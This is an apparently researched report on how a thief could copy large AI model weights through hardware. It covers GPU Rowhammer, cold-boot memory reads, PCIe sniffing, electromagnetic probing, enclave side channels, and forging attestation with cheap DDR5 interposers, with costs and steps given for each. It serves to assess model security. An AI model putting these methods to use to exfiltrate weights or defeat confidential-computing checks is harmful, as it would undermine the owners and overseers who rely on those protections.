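On the A6000 with ECC on, hammering four banks caused 94 detected errors and one silent one. The silent error and 26 of the detected ones were in usable positions. The silent error gave the researchers root control even with the IOMMU on, while the detected errors did so only with it off. Preparation took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

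A silent error leaves a weight thief's access in place, so they could read all of the card's memory at leisure. After a detected error they have only 10 milliseconds, enough to read about 70 to 200 MB of a 140 GB model at the fastest speeds measured in the key-theft experiment. They would have to use that time to become root instead, and then wait for the operator to restart the model server. Everyone using the card would notice the crash, though they might not know its cause.

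ECC no longer rules out the attack, but the result with ECC on is narrower than the headlines suggest. Lasting access depended on one silent error on one card. The four banks tested are only about 1% of that card's memory, so there are probably more such errors, but nobody has shown how common they are. The test also relied on the attacker having the card to themselves, which made it possible to predict where the driver would place data. Another customer's model on the card would make that harder. Nobody has yet shown a co-tenant stealing weights from a card with ECC on.

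### Cards with HBM

Every flip described so far on a graphics card happened in GDDR6 memory. The datacentre GPUs that run the largest models, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, use HBM, and nobody has published a Rowhammer flip on one. The GPUHammer project page reports no flips on an A100. *GPUThor*'s stronger method produced none on an A30, which also uses HBM. It also failed on several GDDR cards, including the L4 and L40 server cards.

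These failures are only weak evidence that HBM is safe. On the A30 and the other cards that resisted, the researchers tested only 1 GB of memory each, using patterns they had developed for a different kind of chip. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests of HBM2 chips in which bits began to flip after about 20,000 accesses to a neighbouring row. The vulnerable GDDR6 cards needed somewhat fewer, between 12,000 and 16,000. The built-in defence may therefore be what protects the HBM cards, and researchers have got past such defences on other memory several times. Nvidia's security notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, the generations of its current datacentre cards.

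Newer memory also has an extra layer of error correction inside the chips. This should make attacks harder, although Rowhammer attacks have already overcome similar error correction in ordinary host memory. The A100 and later server cards can also confine a detected error to the program that encountered it, so that other customers' programs keep running, but this doesn't protect against errors that the ECC fails to detect.

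### Do large models share GPUs at all?

A co-tenant attack works only if the attacker shares hardware with the model, and none of these studies measured how often valuable models run on shared hardware. The largest probably rarely do. Providers share GPUs because many jobs need less than a whole card. A 140 GB model needs at least four 46 GB cards, and its operator wants any leftover memory for users' conversations, which leaves little to rent to another customer.

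A nearly full card would also make the attack harder. The page-table attack in *GPUBreach* used about 16 GB of memory at its most demanding stage. A 48 GB card had room for that alongside a 16 GB model, but would not alongside a 40 GB one. Controlling one card's memory also gives the attacker only the part of the model stored on that card, unless they can go on to take over the host.

Small models are much more exposed. A company that has fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights may well run it on part of a workstation card in the cloud, and until now it had little reason to use ECC. The researchers copied whole models in a minute and a half in almost exactly this situation.

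## Attackers with physical access to the hardware

An attacker who can open the machine's case does not need an account on it. The attacker could be a datacentre technician, someone who has stolen a device, or a customer who bought a machine with a licensed model inside it.

Attackers with physical access can cut the power and read what remains in the memory chips, record the traffic on a bus while the machine runs, or probe the package that contains the accelerator. Researchers have recovered whole models from chilled memory chips and from bus recordings, but only small models on cheap hardware. Probing the package has produced much less.

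### Reading memory after a power cut

Ordinary working memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the machine refreshes every cell many times a second. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that most DRAM still keeps its contents for several seconds without power at room temperature, even after removal from the motherboard. Cold slows the leak, and according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023), Halderman's group kept 99.9% of a chip's data intact for minutes by cooling it to −50 °C with a can of compressed air.

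A cold-boot attack exploits this. *CODIC* (2021) describes two versions. The attacker either moves the memory to their own machine or restarts the victim's machine with a small program that copies the memory out. Either way, the power can be off only briefly, so the work at the machine takes minutes. The operator of a busy service would notice the machine going offline, but on an unattended device the outage could pass for an ordinary power failure.

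*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes a cold-boot attack that steals neural networks from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, connected to an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. Intel's software can encrypt the stored model, but the Pi has to decrypt it before passing it to the stick, so the researchers attacked the Pi's memory instead of the accelerator. They chilled the memory with an air duster, restarted the Pi with their own software and saved the data that remained. (The paper calls this memory SRAM, but a Pi's main memory is DRAM.) They put the cost at under $10.

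The researchers recovered about 99.96% of the data at −30 °C and 99% at −20 °C, but only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack hardly helped, because the same bits mostly failed each time. A majority vote over repeated dumps still left about 0.04% of the data wrong.

The architecture was easy to repair because it was in a structured text file. The researchers fixed it with a syntax checker and a dictionary, and succeeded in all 100 attempts on each model. They also learned from the repaired file how many weights to look for.

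To correct the weights, the researchers relied on trained weights usually being small numbers. A wrong bit in a weight's exponent can make the weight extremely large or almost zero. They treated any weight outside the range from −5 to 5 as an error and halved it until it fitted, and they doubled values implausibly close to zero. They could not detect errors in the sign or the less significant digits, so they left those alone.

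This was enough to copy six small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with a relative loss of accuracy of at most 0.5%, so the copy of a model that scored 80% would score at least 79.6%. For one model, images altered to fool the original were also tested on the copy, and on average nearly 98% of them fooled it too, which suggests high fidelity.

The reported error figures don't quite match, however. Won and colleagues say that 0.04% of the weights were affected, but also that only 0.00027% of the 1 bits in memory flipped to 0, with even fewer errors in the other direction. At 32 bits per weight, those bit errors would damage fewer than 0.01% of the weights. It is therefore unclear how damaged the tested copies were, though the dumps had very few errors by either figure.

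Earlier cold-boot attacks had much higher error rates. When the researchers applied those rates (1% of ones and 0.1% of zeros flipped), some copies lost 70% of their accuracy. The researchers repaired these copies by distillation, training them on the original model's answers to other images. This brought most of the losses below 10%, although the largest loss on CIFAR-10 was still nearly 14%.

They also tested whether the damaged weights were useful. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, their basic model lost about 4% of its accuracy when they started from the damaged weights, and 34% when they trained the same architecture from scratch. This comparison probably overstates the value of the weights, because the repaired copy was also trained on the original model's outputs and the model trained from scratch apparently was not.

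Cold-boot attacks could expose a model's weights if the server's host memory still contains a cached copy of the weight file. The attacker would need every memory module that held part of it. Many machines also scramble the data they write to memory, though Won and colleagues cite a successful attack on scrambled memory. At an error rate of 0.04%, a model with 70 billion weights would have 28 million incorrect weights. None of these experiments shows how well a language model would work with that many errors.

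None of them reads GPU memory either. An attacker cannot unplug HBM and move it to another machine, so they would have to restart the same GPU and read the memory before anything erased it. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that when an operator switches the H100's confidential mode on or off, the GPU resets and blocks access to its memory until the memory is wiped. Nertney presents this as a protection against cold-boot attacks, but the wipe accompanies that reset and not necessarily every power cut.

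### Listening on the PCIe bus

Data crosses a PCIe bus as electrical signals on copper lines, and an instrument placed between the card and its slot can record the signals without disturbing them. Hardware engineers use these instruments, called protocol analysers, to debug new chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes them as quite common in the industry. The analyser sends nothing, so there is little for software to detect, but anyone who opens the case can see it.

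Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used an analyser to recover complete models in *Hermes Attack*. Their attacker is a customer who has bought a machine containing the seller's private model, for example for surveillance, and would like to stop paying the licence fee. *Hermes Attack* assumes that the host software and the GPU are well protected, but that the customer can open the case and take as long as they like.

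The tests covered three Nvidia consumer cards (the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti) and three image classifiers. The classifiers were a handwritten-digit recogniser with about 545,000 weights, a ResNet-20 with 274,000 and a VGG16 with 15 million.

When the digit recogniser classified a single image on the GT 730, the researchers captured over a million data packets but needed only about 20,000 of them. The packets also arrived out of order, so the researchers had to match each one to the request it answered.

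They then had to tell commands from weights, which was hard because Nvidia does not document the format. To prepare, they had run models they already knew and learned to recognise the commands that move data to the GPU and those that start a small GPU program. Different types of layer use different programs, so the sequence of programs reveals the architecture. The command that starts a program also contains the address of the data the program will use. The researchers could trace that address back to the transfer that delivered the data and so identify which bytes were the layer's weights.

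Rebuilding a model took between 5 and 17 minutes. Every copy classified exactly as many of the 10,000 test images correctly as its original, whichever card the researchers had eavesdropped on. Accuracy was 98.25% for the digit recogniser, 93.59% for VGG16 and 91.45% for ResNet-20. The comparison covered only accuracy and running time, so it doesn't prove that each copy gave the same answer as its original on every image. But nine exact matches would be unlikely if the recovered weights were wrong.

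The analyser's 8 GB of storage, half of it for each direction of traffic, was slightly too little to record a larger version of VGG16. That model takes up only about 500 MB, but the recording contains much more than the weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an analyser with 64 GB, or recording different layers on different runs and joining the results, neither of which they report testing.

### Probing the accelerator package

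A datacentre GPU reads a model's weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) over connections inside the package. The online lecture *HBM* describes a stack of eight memory dies, joined to a processor less than a centimetre away by more than 1,000 connections through a piece of silicon. These connections have no slot or socket where an attacker could insert a device to intercept the data.

Specialists can get inside such packages. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes how the company took apart a recent Nvidia server and analysed the structure and materials of its HBM. But a thief would have to reach the connections while the GPU was still running, because the memory loses its contents without power. That is much harder than a teardown and could easily destroy an expensive GPU.

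The memory's speed also makes its traffic hard to record. VentureBeat gives the HBM bandwidth of each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system as about 8 TB per second, which would fill a 64 GB buffer in about eight milliseconds. But the GPU reads the same weights repeatedly, so an attacker who missed some would have many more chances to capture them.

Jain and colleagues write that hardware probing can recover weights from HBM, which holds them unencrypted even on GPUs with confidential computing. However, the physical-access demonstration they cite, the Hermes attack, recorded PCIe traffic and did not probe HBM.

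Researchers have obtained information from accelerator packages only through electromagnetic signals, so these attacks are side channels rather than memory reads. The signal depends slightly on the numbers the chip is processing. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess possible values for a weight, calculate the signal each value should produce, and pick the one that best fits the recordings.

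*BarraCUDA* (2023) applied this to an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for use in devices. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the measurements took 10 days and about 15 million recordings. The attacker also had to know the model's architecture and choose its inputs.

The *Kraken* attack is far more efficient. It used a probe over the exposed chip of a newer Jetson to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The attack needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average (the paper gives both figures). Combining several signals reduced this to about 10,000 for one weight.

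A 70-billion-weight model has over 240 million times as many weights as that layer. Choosing convenient inputs also doesn't work on a language model, because the model first converts each word into a fixed set of numbers that the attacker cannot adjust. On a larger GPU, the attacker would have to remove the heatsink to get the probe close enough, which could make the GPU overheat and shut down.

The same researchers also tried an attack from a distance, which would leave no trace on the machine. They put an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090 graphics card, behind glass, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. For each of three matrices, they assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find the eighth among about 5,100 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.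 The researchers say the attack is not yet practical.

### In a datacentre in 2026

Of these attacks, PCIe listening looks the most likely to work on a large model, provided that the traffic is unencrypted. The recording instrument must be in place when the model loads, but installing it can lead to a reload. The attacker would normally have to shut the machine down to insert the instrument between a GPU and its slot, and if the operator then restarts the same model on that machine, the weights cross the bus again. The attacker would have more trouble explaining the shutdown and coming back for the recording.

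The Hermes attack also involved only one GPU. If a 140 GB model is split evenly across four cards, each card receives 35 GB, and the attacker needs four instruments or four visits. A 64 GB analyser that divides its storage equally between traffic to and from the card can hold only 32 GB of incoming data, less than one card's share. At the overhead that Zhu and colleagues saw with the larger VGG16, the recording for each card would take up about 280 GB, though large transfers may well be more efficient. These are limits of particular test instruments, and a well-funded attacker could probably get past them.

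The equipment is also getting cheaper. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, writes that intercepting data on a bus once took million-dollar equipment, but graduate students can now build a working interposer (a device that sits between a component and its connector) on a small budget. However, Keysight is describing attacks on encrypted host memory, whose modules plug into sockets, unlike HBM.

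A model spread over several GPUs also creates traffic between them. On Nvidia machines, much of it travels over NVLink, a connection that carries up to 1.8 TB per second for each GPU in a GB300 system. While the model answers requests, this traffic is mostly intermediate results, so a listener would learn most about the weights when one GPU copied them to another. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's confidential mode for groups of Hopper GPUs leaves NVLink unencrypted, while the equivalent mode for the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypts it.

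Recent research on NVLink has revealed how much data passes and when, but not the data itself. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used software to measure delays and read traffic counters on two older generations of GPU. They could tell which of 18 applications was running, scoring up to 97.78% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. They could also recognise which 3D character a program was drawing, even from another virtual machine.

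Nobody appears to have published a result in 2025 or 2026 showing recovery of a full model by physically reading HBM or the links between accelerators. A capable intelligence service would have little reason to publish one, so the lack of one is only moderate evidence that nobody can do it. Nvidia's confidential mode is meant to defeat interposers on PCIe and host memory, but Nvidia doesn't promise protection against every physical attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

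If the GPUs are not in confidential mode, a technician may be able to get the weights more easily by logging into the server's baseboard management controller than by opening the case. Datacentre servers usually contain this controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that someone who logs into it can get full access to everything in the machine. In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the controller's routes to customers' data and disable a debugging port called JTAG.

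## Whether encrypted memory stops the attacker

Nvidia's confidential mode is part of confidential computing, which lets a model's owner use a machine without trusting its administrators. In practice the GPU still needs the plain weights to do its arithmetic, so they remain in the machine, and confidential computing tries to confine them to places that only software approved by the owner can read.

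Encrypted memory stops most administrators and people who listen on the PCIe bus. It is much less effective against someone with both root and physical access, because researchers have used that combination to forge the attestation an owner uses to check that the machine is safe.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

On servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a smaller area, called an enclave, that holds a single program.

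Nvidia publishes little about how its GPUs join such a virtual machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked much of it out for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by modifying the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver and comparing what they saw with the company's patents. With the owner's part added, a protected model starts roughly like this:

1. The CPU creates the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never gets. Data inside the CPU chip stay plain, and the chip encrypts them on their way out to memory.
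2. The GPU starts its security processors, which run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for the different kinds of traffic between them.
4. The GPU closes its protected memory and most of its control registers to the host.
5. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, using a key that depends on a secret burned into the chip at the factory. A verifier checks the signature and compares the report with Nvidia's reference values. The CPU supplies a similar signed report, called a quote, about the virtual machine.
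6. The owner checks this evidence and only then sends the key to the weight file. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and encrypts them again for the trip across PCIe, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a slightly different order, in which the GPU releases its traffic keys only after attestation succeeds. This makes little difference to the owner, who sends the key that decrypts the weights last in either case.

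Gu and colleagues tested the fourth step by acting as a hostile host. They tried to read all of the GPU's control registers, which took about 4.2 million reads. Nearly 8% of the reads returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) with it on. Nvidia does not document what those locations do, so the researchers could not tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

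### Encrypted on the bus, plain in the GPU

In this arrangement, only the host's memory is encrypted. The GPU stores the weights unencrypted, protected only by access rules. It blocks requests from the host, and its copy engines encrypt whatever leaves the protected region for unprotected memory. Jain and colleagues attribute this choice to speed, because encrypting GPU memory would slow every read of the weights.

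Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts its GPU memory (HBM). Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it does, but they could not get a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode to test. Jain and colleagues, writing a year later, say that neither Hopper nor Blackwell does. The 2026 Blackwell benchmark describes encryption on PCIe and on NVLink, the connection between GPUs, but mentions none for GPU memory, so Jain and colleagues are probably right.

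The rules protect the data as long as every request for it has to go through the GPU's own circuits. They don't stop someone who has opened the package and attached a probe to the HBM, an attack that Gu and colleagues list as outside what the technology is meant to withstand.

The encrypted bus also leaks a little information. Gu and colleagues traced six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU. On several of them, only the contents were encrypted, and the host could still read message headers or see when the GPU was wiping memory. The duration of large transfers also depended on their size. An attacker could use this to learn something about the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder or suppress some commands, but none of this exposed weights.

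This evidence is incomplete, however, because the weights travel by the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and most of CUDA's software is closed. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect encryption keys, as they would expect, but call their account of what it does with them "reasoned speculation". The weights therefore probably cross the bus safely, but this conclusion relies partly on Nvidia's own claims.

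### What it costs, and who uses it

The main objection to this kind of protection used to be that it slowed the model down. Chrapek and colleagues ran a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on a rented H100, with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced the text produced per second by 4 to 8%. The loss shrank when the server handled more requests together, because the GPU then spent more time on arithmetic and less on starting jobs and moving data.

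*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a bigger slowdown. Users waited about 21% longer for answers from Mistral-7B and 27 to 30% longer for those from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights. These figures don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because Chrapek and colleagues measured output per second on a machine with an AMD processor, while the later benchmark measured waiting times at a fixed rate of requests on an Intel one. On a busy server, a small loss of speed can lengthen the queue a lot.

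The slowdown was worse for models that need several GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues report that H100s in confidential mode had to send their traffic to each other through the host, because NVLink was not protected. Traffic between rented machines was slower still, at 3 GB per second instead of 40. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink should remove much of the slowdown between GPUs in the same machine.

An owner who wants the weights encrypted whenever they are in memory can run the model on CPUs instead. Chrapek and colleagues measured a performance overhead from TDX of 5 to 11% on a single processor and 12 to 24% across two. All of these overheads are far smaller than that of homomorphic encryption, which they put at up to 10,000 times the normal running time.

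Nobody seems to have published figures on what share of commercial models run on GPUs with confidential mode switched on. There is more information about which clouds sell such GPUs. In 2025, according to Chrapek and colleagues, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in confidential mode as a regular product, and no cloud offered Blackwell that way. Google announced confidential H100 machines for its container service in May 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. By August 2026, researchers were benchmarking Blackwell. Price may affect adoption more than speed does. For small workloads, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential GPU could cost twice as much per word as a protected CPU.

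### Inferring weights from the instructions a program runs

Memory encryption hides a program's data, but the operating system can still interrupt the program and see which memory pages it touches. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker with root control of the host but no physical access can recover weights from an SGX enclave this way.

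An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Many activation functions use the exponential function, which ordinary mathematical libraries compute by different methods for different inputs, such as a shorter one for very large inputs. Spielman and colleagues interrupted the enclave after every instruction and counted the instructions to learn which method it had used.

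Suppose the program changes route when the sum reaches a known threshold $T$. The attacker sets every input except one to zero and adjusts that one, $x$, until the route changes. At that point:

$$xw + b = T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{T - b}{x}$$

The bias $b$ is also unknown, so a neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, and the attacker needs at least 12 independent equations to solve for them.

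The main target was a small network that predicts insurance costs. Its first layer has 100 neurons with 11 inputs each, and the attack estimated all 1,200 of the layer's weights and biases. With 20 search steps for each equation, this took $12 \times 100 \times 20 = 24{,}000$ queries, plus some preparation. The average error was 0.008, but the worst was 4.5, which could spoil a copy. With 55 steps, the worst error fell to 0.15.

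They did not recover the network's later layers. On an even smaller network, which multiplies two numbers, they again solved the first layer and then tried the second. For one neuron in the second layer, they found 35 sets of inputs at which the route changed, more than the five equations they needed. But they could not solve for the weights because they could not tell which sign went with each set.

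The attack also depends on how the software is written. Spielman and colleagues surveyed popular machine-learning libraries and found that some functions leaked and others did not, mostly by accident. In PyTorch, the sigmoid function leaked, but softmax was safe on processors with certain vector instructions. Developers could fix this by writing code that follows the same execution path for every input, as cryptographers already do. Limiting the size of inputs or the number of queries would also make the attack harder.

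Researchers have interrupted programs in the same way under TDX and AMD's equivalent, so moving from SGX to a protected virtual machine does not solve the problem. Large language models are a poor target for this attack because their users send words and cannot choose the numbers that enter the first layer, and because most of the calculation happens on a GPU, where the host cannot count instructions this way.

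### Inferring a model from repeated ciphertext

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If a program writes the value $v$ to the address $a$, the processor stores

$$c = E(v \oplus m) \oplus m, \qquad m = T(a)$$

where $E$ is encryption with the secret key, $T$ here turns the address into a mask and $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits. Nothing in the formula changes over time. The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who sees two identical ciphertexts there knows that the program wrote the same value twice, without knowing what it was.

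*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these repeats. The attacker records, for each address, whether each write leaves the ciphertext unchanged. The weights are already in memory when the model starts running, so the repeats come from intermediate results of the calculation. The repeats depend on the weights only indirectly and incompletely, and the researchers did not try to recover the weights themselves.

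They trained a second neural network to turn a record of repeats into weights for a substitute model. For training, they made small models for many tasks and recorded the repeats each produced. They could then feed in a record from an unknown model and get a substitute that did roughly the same job, without querying the original or knowing its architecture.

The table shows some results for one architecture, ResNet. Fidelity is the share of test images on which the substitute and the original gave the same answer. The originals were 90 to 95% accurate on all these tasks.

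| Task | Substitutes voting | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of chest X-ray | 1 | 88–90% | 86–89% |
| Two kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 78–86% | 78–82% |
| Ten kinds of object (ImageNet) | 1 | 70–75% | 68–73% |
| Ten kinds of object (ImageNet) | 21 | 93–95% | 91–94% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the two-class tasks, so 78% is only about 28 points better than chance. The ten-class result with voting is much stronger, but it needs a record of at least ten runs of the original, one for each class.

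The researchers simulated the records for all the ResNet models because the tool for capturing them on AMD hardware did not work with the current firmware. They say the simulated and real records matched on programs where they could compare the two. They used a coarser tool to capture records from a larger image model, a vision transformer, but generated only the weights of its attention layers and assumed the rest of the model was public.

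Chip makers have since made the ciphertext harder to get. AMD's Zen 5 server processors can hide it from the hypervisor. On Intel's server processors, software outside the protected area gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext when it tries to read protected memory, according to a technical paper from Intel (2026). An attacker on such a machine would have to tap the memory physically.

Running the model on a GPU also removes most of what *HyperTheft* relies on. GPU memory contains no ciphertext to compare, and Gu and colleagues found that PCIe encryption uses a counter that changes after every message, so the same data does not produce the same ciphertext twice. The attack is a threat to small models running on protected CPUs, but nobody has shown that it works on a large language model.

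### Forging the attestation

Repeated ciphertext was more dangerous when the secret was a signing key. In 2025, three groups of results showed that an attacker with physical access could obtain the keys used to sign attestations. With these keys, the attacker could forge an attestation and trick an owner into sending the weights to an unprotected machine.

All three attacks used an interposer between a memory module and its socket. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue only read the traffic to DDR4 memory, the older kind of server memory, and worked out what certain ciphertexts stood for. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with the traffic so that two addresses led to the same place in memory, which let the attacker read and change an SGX enclave's data. Keysight puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000.

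In *TEE.fail*, first disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the listening attack to current servers. They built an interposer for the newer DDR5 memory for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs root control to route the right data through the tapped module and pause the protected program at the right moments.

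The target was the key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestations. When the protected software signs something, it repeatedly uses values from a small table, in an order determined by the secret key. The attacker cannot decrypt these values but can recognise them when they recur, because the memory encryption includes no random or changing input. The order of the values then reveals the key. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers did include such an input, but it could protect only 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to support up to 1 TB.

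Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says about 15. Either would fit into a maintenance visit, although installing the interposer normally means switching the machine off.

With the key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a quote for any software on any computer, and it passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU's own signature. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, which worked because the forged CPU quote made the software presenting it appear trustworthy. This let them run GPU workloads, including a front end for a language model, with no protection.

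The researchers did not steal a commercial model's weights, but doing so would take few further steps. An owner who relied on attestation alone would see valid reports and send the decryption key. The attacker could then save the weights from an ordinary, unprotected machine, without reading the memory of a protected GPU. The machine the attacker tapped to get the signing key need not be the one that was supposed to run the model.

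Whether this would work against a particular owner depends on who can request the key. Chuang and colleagues attacked software used in blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere, so an attacker needed little more than a valid attestation. An AI developer that contracts for servers in a known building can also check which machine sent the request, though an insider at the provider might be able to redirect it.

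### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to stop this attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope and confirms that this one affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

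The reply is consistent with what Intel published in 2021, and it is reasonable if the customer trusts the provider to guard the building. It is less reasonable for a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, which has both root control of the machines and physical access to them.

Intel's technical paper of April 2026 rates protection of confidentiality against physical attackers as "partial", because the encryption works only against someone who sees the ciphertext once. It therefore protects against a cold-boot attack, where the attacker gets a single copy of the memory, but not against an interposer that watches the same address for several minutes. Software can mix random data into its secrets, but the paper says that doing so once only makes the attacker's list of known ciphertexts longer. The random data would have to change with every write, which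 takes extra memory.

Some newer Intel processors also have a mode that detects tampering with memory. Intel (2025) recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it does not help against TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without altering it.

No fix is expected for existing processors. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change how the memory encryption works. In its security report for 2026, Intel promotes TDX Connect as a way to protect AI workloads from end to end. Chrapek and colleagues describe TDX Connect and AMD's counterpart as ways to reduce the overhead of moving data between the CPU and the GPU, so they would make protection faster without changing the encryption that TEE.fail exploits. Nvidia's most relevant improvement, encrypted NVLink on Blackwell, protects a connection that TEE.fail doesn't attack.

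Operators have changed their practices more than the hardware has changed. Chuang and colleagues report that several networks that relied on attestation are starting to check where a machine is, or to accept only listed processors in places they consider secure. An AI developer could likewise release its weights only to processors it has approved in advance. A signing key taken from a second-hand server would then be useless, and the attacker would have to tap one of the approved machines.

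### Which attackers are left

If confidential mode works as Nvidia says, it stops attackers from copying the weights by listening on PCIe or by chilling the host's memory modules and taking them away. It also mostly removes the threat from other customers on the same GPU, because at least until 2025 Nvidia did not support confidential mode on GPUs split into partitions. Gu and colleagues gave the whole GPU to a single virtual machine.

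When memory is encrypted, a provider's administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, needs a flaw in the protection to read it. Such flaws turn up regularly: Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of weaknesses in TDX and SEV-SNP, and Unmitigated Risk records that in February 2025 Google found a way to load malicious microcode into AMD processors. Manufacturers can usually patch these flaws, so the attacker has to find a new one or a machine that nobody has updated. That is a large improvement on an unprotected host, where the same person could read the memory at will.

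An insider who has root control and can also open the case is far better placed. The equipment costs less than $1,000, and the flaw will last as long as the processors do. The owner's best defence is to know who has access to each machine. This means trusting the provider to some extent, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

The developer's own administrators also remain a threat, because they work inside the protected virtual machine. Any specialist who can probe HBM in a running GPU remains a threat as well.

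## From captured bytes to a working copy

A thief who has copied a server's GPU memory has a large file of unlabelled numbers. To run the model, they have to sort those numbers back into the right matrices, and to keep it they have to get the file out of the datacentre. Researchers have done the sorting for small image classifiers captured from a PCIe bus or from chilled memory. There is less evidence that a thief could get a working copy of a large language model this way. *GPUBreach* reports leaking such models' weights from GPU memory, but a thief would still have to turn the leaked weights into a running model.

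A thief who gets the raw dump out can sort it afterwards on their own machines. The operator can't watch them there, so it matters little whether the sorting takes hours or weeks.

### What a dump leaves out

A weight file names each matrix, or tensor in programmers' language, and records its shape and number format. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, found that machine-learning frameworks keep these records in host memory and use the GPU to store only the numbers, one tensor after another. Someone who has nothing but the GPU's contents therefore lacks:

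- the boundaries between tensors
- the shape of each tensor (16 numbers could be a 4 × 4 matrix or a 2 × 8 one)
- the order of the layers
- the number format
- the way the operator split the model across GPUs

Much of this follows from the architecture, which determines the number and size of the matrices in each layer. A company that fine-tunes a public model normally keeps its architecture. For other models, Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred architectures from memory traces and from the programs the GPU runs.

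The number format is fairly easy to work out, because only a few formats are in common use and trained weights are mostly small numbers, so a wrong guess produces many implausible values. Heavily rounded models are harder, since the thief also has to match separate scaling factors to the right weights.

The split across GPUs is mainly a problem for a thief who failed to copy the memory of every GPU. In a common arrangement, each GPU holds a strip of every large matrix, and the GPUs add up their results. A thief with memory dumps from all four GPUs could leave the model in four parts and run it on four GPUs.

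Layer order is harder to recover because most layers of a language model have identical shapes, but the way the serving software allocates memory helps the thief. For speed, PyTorch, which vLLM relies on for GPU memory, reserves large unbroken regions and fills them in the order in which the weights load. In an example from Jain and colleagues, five consecutive layers start at exactly equal intervals in memory.

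A language model also needs its tokenizer, the table that converts text into the numbers the model accepts. The tokenizer is normally in host memory or in a file, so a dump of GPU memory will probably not include it. Some developers publish their tokenizers.

### Rebuilding a model with the host's records

An attacker who can also read host memory has a much easier task, because it contains the missing records. Oygenblik and colleagues built a tool, AiP, that uses these records, though they designed it for investigators rather than thieves. Their example is a self-driving car that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The manufacturer's original file would not include the changes to the model since then, so the investigator needs the version in the car's memory.

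AiP takes one image of host memory and one of GPU memory. It finds the program's description of the model in the host image, including the name and shape of each layer, and follows the program's pointers to the matching weights in the GPU image. It then builds an empty model with the same structure on another computer and fills in the weights.

The researchers tested five architectures, four image classifiers and a small network that judged film reviews. They ran each in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow, another framework, which made 30 models. AiP recovered every layer and weight of all 30. The rebuilt models ran on a machine with a different operating system and graphics card, and each had the same accuracy as its original to a tenth of a percentage point. These accuracies ranged from 64.1% to 98.5%.

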